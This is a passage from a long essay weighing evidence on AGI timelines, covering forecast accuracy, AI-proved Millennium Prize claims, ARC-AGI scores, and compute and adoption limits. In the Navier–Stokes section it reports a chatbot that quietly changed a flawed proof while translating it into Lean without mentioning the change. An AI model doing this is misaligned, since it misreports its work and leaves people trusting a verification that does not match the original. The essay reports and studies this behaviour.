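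Todd has a stake in whether past forecasts were too slow, because in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Critics accused him of falling for AI companies' hype. If nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress, he was right to take the companies seriously. He does publish his misses. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within the range he had given and two were much too slow. A bigger problem is the choice of questions. Forecasters like benchmarks because a computer can score them, but those are also the tasks AI companies can most easily train models to do, and the table includes no forecasts about robots.

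Some forecasts expected progress too soon. Todd found that company leaders had mostly been slightly over-optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. He calls this a small error, which is fair for a product launch, but eighteen months is three times as long as six. The same factor would turn a five-year forecast into a fifteen-year wait. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario *AI 2027* described, but its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

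Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. So people who expected rapid progress on tests and slow change in the economy have been more accurate recently. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario about the years up to 2026, and Williams, who is sceptical of the shortest timelines, says it has held up surprisingly well. Moravec and Kurzweil forecast hardware well, but their forecasts of what it would do were much worse.

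### The mathematical results of 2026

The forecasts were furthest off about research mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when a machine would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. He gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it soon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

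Whether the forecast has already failed depends on how well other people have checked two claims.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had set the system to work on all six unsolved prize problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the researcher Noam Brown. Up to 10,000 copies of the system worked for about 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean took another 17.

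Lean checks only the logic, so people still have to confirm that the code states the right problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed this. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) later compared the code with OpenAI's written paper and found that they contain different proofs. In one place, OpenAI's paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker result.

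A mismatch like this can easily arise when an AI does the translating. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and a false proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the translated proof, although the original was still wrong.

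Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the written argument still needs the same kind of review as any other long proof.

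Credit is disputed too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, and Buckmaster says OpenAI began only after hearing about their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before publication. On 20 November the pair released a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. The same paper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

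#### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has had much better checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after four tests:

1. The statement is the one that experts had already written and vetted for Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
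4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

The tests follow Xena's guide *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The guide responded to the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI had released in October. Only about 45% of those came with any Lean code, nobody had systematically run the tests on them, and OpenAI's authors had to withdraw three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. So the claim that AI has solved hundreds of open problems needs more caution than the Riemann result. OpenAI's claim to have proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, can't count yet because a committee is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until it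 is convinced.

Neither the Riemann nor the Navier–Stokes prize has an official winner. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, accepts that the Riemann proof has passed formal verification but says an "arduous" journey to human understanding lies ahead. It still refers to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem is settled. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the institute has not decided what to do about a prize whose rules predate modern AI.

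#### What this does to the 2054 forecast

The AI researchers were asked about machines, so it matters how much people helped with each result. OpenAI's system seems to have needed little mathematical guidance, but outsiders know less about whether its paper is right. The Riemann proof is about as certain as a proof can be without a human reader, but Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a version of the problem that he understood. A strict judge could still say that no machine has met the standard alone with a fully checked proof, but it would be hard to argue that this will take until 2054.

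Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which takes money and steady work and is fairly easy to schedule, from "insight", which can't be scheduled. They gave the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. OpenAI's effort on Navier–Stokes looks much more like grind. It used thousands of copies of a model, which produced 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a few days. If computing power can produce insights in other fields too, the ideas John McCarthy said were missing are a weaker reason to expect a long wait.

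However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case, and the Riemann Hypothesis may have been within human reach at the same time. Mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

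## Whether present systems lack something essential

People who expect a long wait can accept all the mathematical results of 2026 and still say that today's methods lack something human intelligence needs. Many AI researchers agree. In a survey for a March 2025 report by the main American AI society (AAAI 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 475 people answered, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. People who see unreleased models were therefore a small minority of respondents.

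According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report also lists what researchers think is missing: long-term planning, continuous learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and an understanding of physical reality.

None of this gives a date for AGI, because the survey question was about current approaches and researchers keep inventing new ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 76% chance that AGI needs a new method. If such methods take five years to arrive on average, there is a 72% chance that researchers will have everything they need within five years. If they take fifty years on average, the chance of having everything within five years is 31%. The 76% comes from the survey, which gives no estimate of how long new methods take to arrive.

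In September 2024, only months before the survey, OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that tests how well AI learns new tasks, ranks such systems alongside the invention of language models in importance. It also says that AGI still needs new ideas, which agrees with the 76% but doesn't imply a long wait.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

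François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A program may be skilled at a task because it has seen a million examples, but he calls it intelligent only to the extent that it can learn new skills from little experience. In 2024 he said that language models were a dead end on the way to AGI, and that OpenAI had set the field back five to ten years by drawing money away from other ideas. In October 2026 Afifi-Sabet repeated this in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and added that no model had come close to passing Chollet's tests, which was wrong by then.

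In the first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule, such as "fill every enclosed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

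When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the best reasoning models scored in the low single digits. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest, which strictly limited computing power, reached 24%. Much of the progress came from "refinement loops", in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and tries again. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026, and both grid tests were effectively saturated by March, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

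ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The test also counts the player's actions, because a system that wins by trying everything hasn't learned much. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

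Rapid improvement came within six months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the "harness", the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
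| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. OpenAI had already found in July that these two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

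Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same mistake before pointing out that the two numbers come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise.

It is less obvious which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to how they play. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

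With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, not expert players. Before the test came out, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. Before any of these results, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, their rules never vary and their goals are fixed, unlike most of the real world. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra uses actions efficiently, but its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Companies can also practise on the 25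 public games, although the scores above come from games that ARC Prize does not publish.

So the strong claim, that models of this kind can't learn an unfamiliar task from little experience, has failed a test that its best-known advocate designed. The weaker claim that they can't do it when the rules are messy and nobody has defined success has not been refuted. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a huge online game shop. If that happens, it would count heavily against the weaker claim too.

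### Learning on the job

A new bookkeeper is slow in her first week and much better after three months, because she has learned things like which supplier always invoices late. A language model doesn't improve this way, because its developers freeze its weights after training. During a job, it can use only what it learned in training and whatever fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. Engineers could keep training it on each day's work, but a network trained this way tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

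Yann LeCun, who invented one of the main types of neural network and ran AI research at Meta until November 2025, says this lack of lasting memory is one reason language models will not reach human level, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Brooks also complains that language models, unlike Bernard Widrow's machine in 1962, don't keep learning while they run.

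In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, also cited the lack of continual learning as one reason he thought useful AI agents were about a decade away. He said you couldn't just tell a model something and expect it to remember.

The gap between Astra's two scores is the best evidence that part of this problem is easier than it looked. The weights were identical in both harnesses, and the model solved almost every game when it could keep its earlier reasoning. Good record-keeping can therefore substitute for much of learning, at least over a few hours. But each game is short, and a bookkeeper in her third month relies on thousands of small experiences that she never wrote down. Notes may not be enough for that, and a model would have to know which ones to consult.

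An employer could settle whether a model can learn on the job by having it do ordinary office work for six months without retraining. If it improved as much as a new employee does, little of the objection would remain. Companies may also manage without such learning, since they can train a new model every few months on the work of the old ones, and every copy of the new model would benefit.

### A model of the physical world

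LeCun's main objection is that language models learn about the world from descriptions of it. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In a calculation he has often given, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain some 2 million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model.

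The calculation is weaker than it sounds, because most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier. Children born blind learn to reason as well as anyone else, so this visual data can't be essential to thought. But they explore the world by touch and hearing, which a model trained on text cannot do.

LeCun wants to build "world models" instead, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict what their own actions would do to it. He raised about $1 billion for a company, AMI, to develop them. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a speech he gave in Seoul in October 2026, in which he accepted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He said that most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he pointed out that no robot can do a task without training for it, and that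 nobody has built a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, even though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

The comparison overstates how quickly a teenager learns to drive, because she has had sixteen years of seeing and moving before her first lesson. But companies have needed enormous amounts of driving data to put driverless taxis on the streets of some cities, and these cars are still restricted to areas their makers have prepared for.

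Astra's games provide some evidence against LeCun. ARC Prize found that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of rules and coordinates, and used them to plan its moves. This is a world model in the ordinary sense, and it didn't require a separate system. But the games are as predictable as mathematics, so they don't test the part of the claim that concerns physical events such as spilled milk or a stuck drawer. A test of that part would be whether a robot run by a language model could do ordinary chores in an unfamiliar kitchen without practicing there.

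LeCun is betting a billion dollars that the missing method can be built, although people who expect a long wait often quote him. He also concedes that language models are good at programming and mathematics, and AI research consists largely of those two. Even if he is right that today's models lack something essential, they may help researchers find it.

### Reliability

Small error rates add up over a long job. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. A system that initially gets 1% of steps wrong can also reach 90% if it notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes.

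Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of language models, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone will never be reliable enough. In a keynote described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's law, and can stop. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, accepts that models have solved some open mathematical problems but denies that success on particular tasks amounts to general intelligence. It argues that general intelligence requires dependable performance in situations nobody has prepared the system for.

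Marcus's favourite evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that reasoning models solved it with a few discs and failed completely with more. Some critics replied that the largest versions need more moves than a model can write out in one answer, since 15 discs take 32,767, but Marcus thinks the replies were weak.

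Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 Tufts University study that avoids this problem because it used only three or four blocks. The researchers compared vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, with a hybrid that used a neural network to recognise the blocks and conventional planning software to choose the moves. The hybrid solved the three-block puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best vision-language-action model. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did.

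The puzzle takes seven moves with three blocks and fifteen with four. If only random errors kept the model's success rate at 34% with three blocks, each move succeeded about 86% of the time, and the model should have solved the four-block version in about 10% of attempts. Its failure on every attempt suggests that it had not learned the rule, although if there were few attempts, this could also be bad luck. The puzzle also suits a planner unusually well because its rules fit in one sentence, whereas nobody can write down the rules for tidying a house.

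Marcus's remedy is "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with conventional code. In November 2026 he said that companies have been building it since late 2023. "Everyone does it now, but nobody wants to admit it," he says in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). In March Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from its programming assistant, Claude Code. Researchers estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. ARC Prize similarly describes the leading systems as increasingly neither purely neural nor purely symbolic.

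The 98.4% is a share of the lines of code and doesn't measure how much that code contributes to the system's intelligence. Unlike the rules of the old expert systems, the code around a modern model mostly handles permissions, tools and memory. Rules can still improve reasoning, though. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program without any neural network that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.5%. Increasingly, models write the symbolic part themselves. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then separate programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

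This makes Marcus hard to refute. If a network surrounded by code becomes reliable, he can say that it needed the code. For a forecast it doesn't matter who gets the credit, and if he is right about what companies are doing, they have spent three years using the ingredient he says networks lack. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) acknowledges an argument that reliability is improving, and replies that it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. Slow improvement could ruin investors, but it would be weak evidence about what machines will be able to do by 2060.

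Andrej Karpathy's change of mind is evidence that AI agents have become more reliable at programming. In October 2025 he said agents "just don't work". In November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and by December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still advised people to watch the agents "like a hawk", because they made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking and seldom asked for clarification.

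*Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Karpathy joined the company in May 2026 to work on using Claude to speed up the training of new models, so he now has a stake in whether present systems lack something essential. By October he was writing that a small group of specialists could do years of work in weeks, although most professionals saw only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*.

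The argument from reliability would no longer hold if clients began to accept AI's work on long and varied jobs without anyone checking it, and the error rate were no worse than a good professional's. Even METR's 80% time horizon is a much lower standard.

### Why robots lag behind

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

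He gave the evolutionary explanation that Mitchell later repeated in her list of fallacies. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, so evolution has had little time to make us good at it. Machines don't inherit skill at seeing and moving, so engineers have to build it.

Moravec's paradox has held up less well for perception. Computers were recognising faces and transcribing speech years before they could prove new theorems, the opposite of the order the paradox predicts. It still holds for movement, especially the use of hands.

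A difference in available data explains this pattern better. People have put trillions of words and billions of pictures online, and networks learned from them. Nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel and how hard they press. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video doesn't record their signals. Brooks argued in 2025 that humanoid robots would therefore not learn dexterity from videos.

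The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If movement is hard because evolution built so much into it, robots may need many decades to master it. If the main problem is missing data, companies can collect it by having people steer robots remotely or letting robots practise in simulation, and progress could be as sudden as it was with language. If robots learned new chores much faster as their makers added data, that would be strong evidence for the second explanation.

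So far the results are modest. Vision-language-action models are popular in robotics, but the best one in the Tufts study failed two-thirds of the time with three blocks. Erdil doesn't expect robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed until next year. A successful demonstration also doesn't guarantee commercial success. Brooks wrote in 1988 that assembly robots had disappointed their makers because they were inflexible, difficult to program and hard to fit into the rest of a factory, problems that demonstrations had obscured.

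### Does the electrician count?

If "surpassing human intelligence" means AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, the lag in robotics hardly matters, and neither does much of LeCun's objection. The remaining doubts are about learning on the job and reliability. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman was talking about computer work when he said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. R&D World quotes him as expecting AI to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Mowshowitz likewise separates the date at which AI acquires an ability from the date at which it affects the physical world.

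The definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) both include physical work such as an electrician's. Someone could therefore concede every point about ARC-AGI-3 and still expect FAOL to take until the next century, because robotics has not yet advanced in a single year as AI did in mathematics in 2026.

But the two dates are connected, since AI that outperformed the best engineers could work on robots too. Erdil gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 58 years earlier than the date AI Impacts got from researchers in December 2024.

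## What could slow progress down

Progress could slow even if present methods aren't missing anything essential. AI companies have made much of their progress by using far more computing power each year. This requires chips, electricity and money, none of which can keep growing at recent rates for long. Governments or the companies themselves could also decide to go slower.

### Chips, electricity and money

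Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) calculates that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase every year. This growth would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and about as much electricity as a large city uses.

In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, by Epoch AI's count. American power stations produce about 500 gigawatts on average, some 530 times as much. If the capacity of the largest data centre doubled every year, it would use a tenth of the country's output in under six years and all of it in about nine. Nobody is going to build a data centre that large, so growth has to slow by the mid-2030s at the latest. Computing power can grow for somewhat longer than electricity use, because newer chips do more computation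 with the same amount of electricity.

Other sources of growth will run out sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, companies have trained their leading models for about 40% longer each year, which has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a company that started later with better chips and methods could overtake it. Epoch AI expects companies to reach that limit around 2027, though they could compensate by using more chips.

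Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to fund larger data centres step by step, checking whether each generation of models earns enough before they pay for the next, although they could in theory pay for enormous ones straight away. Larger projects take longer to finish, so the steps get longer.

AI companies' revenue has kept growing so far. *AI in 2030* relied on it continuing to triple every year. Todd reports that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. One more tripling would bring them to the hundreds of billions that the largest models of 2030 would cost.

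### Soon or much later

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that if computing power is about to grow more slowly, AGI may arrive either fairly soon or much later. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress like that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. If AI hasn't reached the crucial abilities before the slowdown, the wait could last decades.

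Suppose a forecaster gives each tenfold increase in training compute a 10% chance of producing AGI. If compute grows fourfold each year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the chance is about 6% a year. If growth then slows by a factor of 3.5, the same increase takes nearly six years, and the chance falls below 2% a year. AGI could still arrive in the 2040s, but the chance in any one year would be much lower than in the late 2020s.

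The usual reply is that companies also find ways to do more with the same computing power. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms make AI training three times as effective each year, and that better hardware multiplies this gain by a further 1.4. On these figures, effective computing power would grow tenfold every 1.6 years even if AI investment stayed a fixed share of the economy. It has recently grown about tenfold each year, so progress would continue at around 60% of its present pace.

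If computing power grows more slowly, algorithms may improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power to find and test them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and they infer that the two rates must be proportional. If computing power took twice as long to double, so would the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

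Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out, by assumption, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so it can't be evidence against one. METR's study of Anthropic also counts against the idea that AI progress is strictly proportional to growth in training compute, since the company's models began to improve faster without any faster growth in that compute.

Automated research could make up for scarce computing power more completely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period between the Automated Coder and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. In the model:

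- Computing power doubles every six months.
- Four times the computing power only doubles the pace of research.
- For the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the second milestone as at the first.

AI covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three. If computing power stopped growing at the start, the same equations would give a total of about 32 months instead of 18. The extra 14 months would be a long delay for a company but would matter little to somebody who expects to wait a century. The result depends heavily on the assumed tenfold speed-up.

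### Toby Ord's wide range

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the returns to computing power are poor. Developers measure how badly a model predicts text by its "loss". In the best-known scaling laws, loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so a company needs about a million times as much computing power (twenty doublings) to halve the loss. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, that halving it again takes another factor of a million.

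A small fall in loss can still make a model much more useful, so this doesn't imply that progress will stop. Ord argues that steady gains have depended on exponentially growing inputs. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he says that making models larger is already becoming less effective, and that two newer methods soon will too. The first is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A long attempt may yield only one piece of information, whether it worked, and Ord estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour this way than from predicting text. The second is letting a model reason for longer, which costs money every time somebody uses it.

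In February 2026 he expected progress to slow perhaps a little that year, with "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computing power as the earlier stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He thought computing power would become about half as important to progress as it had been since 2020, but acknowledged that researchers might find another way to use it.

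METR saw no sign of slowing at Anthropic in 2026. But Ord had warned that benchmark scores would overstate AI's general abilities, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. His main prediction is about 2027 and later, so nobody can test it yet.

In July 2026, Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*) that his median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gives about a 10% chance that such AI is over a century away.

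Much of that range comes from not knowing which abilities AI still lacks. A model can attempt a mathematical problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that work. Ord says that to learn to run a café this way, it would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. If more computing power hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he would see that as a sign that AGI needs new concepts, which could take a very long time to find. John McCarthy held a similar view, but Ord says when he would start to believe it.

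### Ege Erdil and the revenue trend

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, bases his forecast on revenue instead of benchmarks. Nobody knows what benchmark score AI would need to replace office workers, but we can estimate how much AI that replaced them would earn. He estimates that people worldwide who could work remotely earn a total of about $20 trillion a year, and asks when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that level.

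If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. But its annualized revenue had recently been growing by a fixed amount, about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by 30% each time revenue doubles.

A simplified case shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

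| What happens to the growth rate | Time for seven doublings |
| --- | --- |
| It stays the same | 7 years |
| It falls by 30% with each doubling | 26 years |
| It halves with each doubling | 127 years |

Erdil cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

He gave an independent argument based on computing power. Since evolution has made people efficient at much of their work, he expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, all the Nvidia data-centre chips in the world at the end of 2024 had the computing power of only four million people. If prices kept falling and the world spent $10 trillion a year on chips, their computing power could reach about ten times that of the present human population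 in twenty years. He reached a similar date this way, though the argument is open to all the doubts about comparing brains with computers.

In April 2025, Erdil's median forecast was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. He gave only about a 10% chance that algorithms would improve ten times faster for a few months at some point in the next decade without much more computing power. He thought research was too messy to automate long before other office work, and that even a huge number of AI researchers would be limited by the chips available for their experiments.

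He has since become less sceptical. His 2026 median of 2040 for full automation is five years earlier than his previous date for remote work alone, and his forecasts no longer support a wait of several decades. Early evidence has also gone against his argument about revenue. In 2025 he put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and two companies alone passed $100 billion the following summer. That is still only about 0.5% of the wages he thought AI would have to replace, so growth could slow long before revenue reaches that level.

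### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will change the economy slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares it to electricity. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on the essay, divides the process into four stages:

1. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model.
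2. A company turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes code.
3. Early users adopt it, for example to make simple apps for themselves.
4. People and institutions adapt, perhaps by replacing standard software with programs made for each user.

Better AI models may do little to speed up adoption, because organisations, laws and habits change at their own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite its well-known drawbacks.

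Some industries adopt AI much faster than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, training and integration into hospital routines.

People looking at the same figures disagree about whether AI adoption is fast. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) calls it unprecedented and notes that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% two years earlier. But using AI at work may mean asking it one question a week. Todd reports that AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and expects 12% by 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT's reasoning models came out, fewer than 1% of its users used them on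 any given day.

Even regular users may misjudge how much AI helps them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a METR experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about today's tools, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. The review also notes that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, so the lack of large economic effects from AI so far doesn't rule them out later.

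Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's impacts to be slow, though forecasters sometimes cite them in support of long timelines. If a system reads scans better than any radiologist but waits five years for approval, it has surpassed radiologists at that task five years before patients notice. Slow adoption therefore doesn't directly delay HLMI or FAOL, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if AGI arrives in 2028.

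They also have separate doubts about how capable AI can become. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, partly because they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. On that view, an AI that predicts elections should be compared with a team of forecasters using good software. They also think researchers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens.

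However, capability depends partly on adoption. Customers pay for the next generation of chips, so slow adoption could slow research. Some skills may also take time on the job to learn. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level work. It would not know a company's culture or have lived through a recession, and he guesses that reaching a senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This kind of delay *would* postpone FAOL, because the machine could not do the work until it had the experience.

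### Slowing down on purpose

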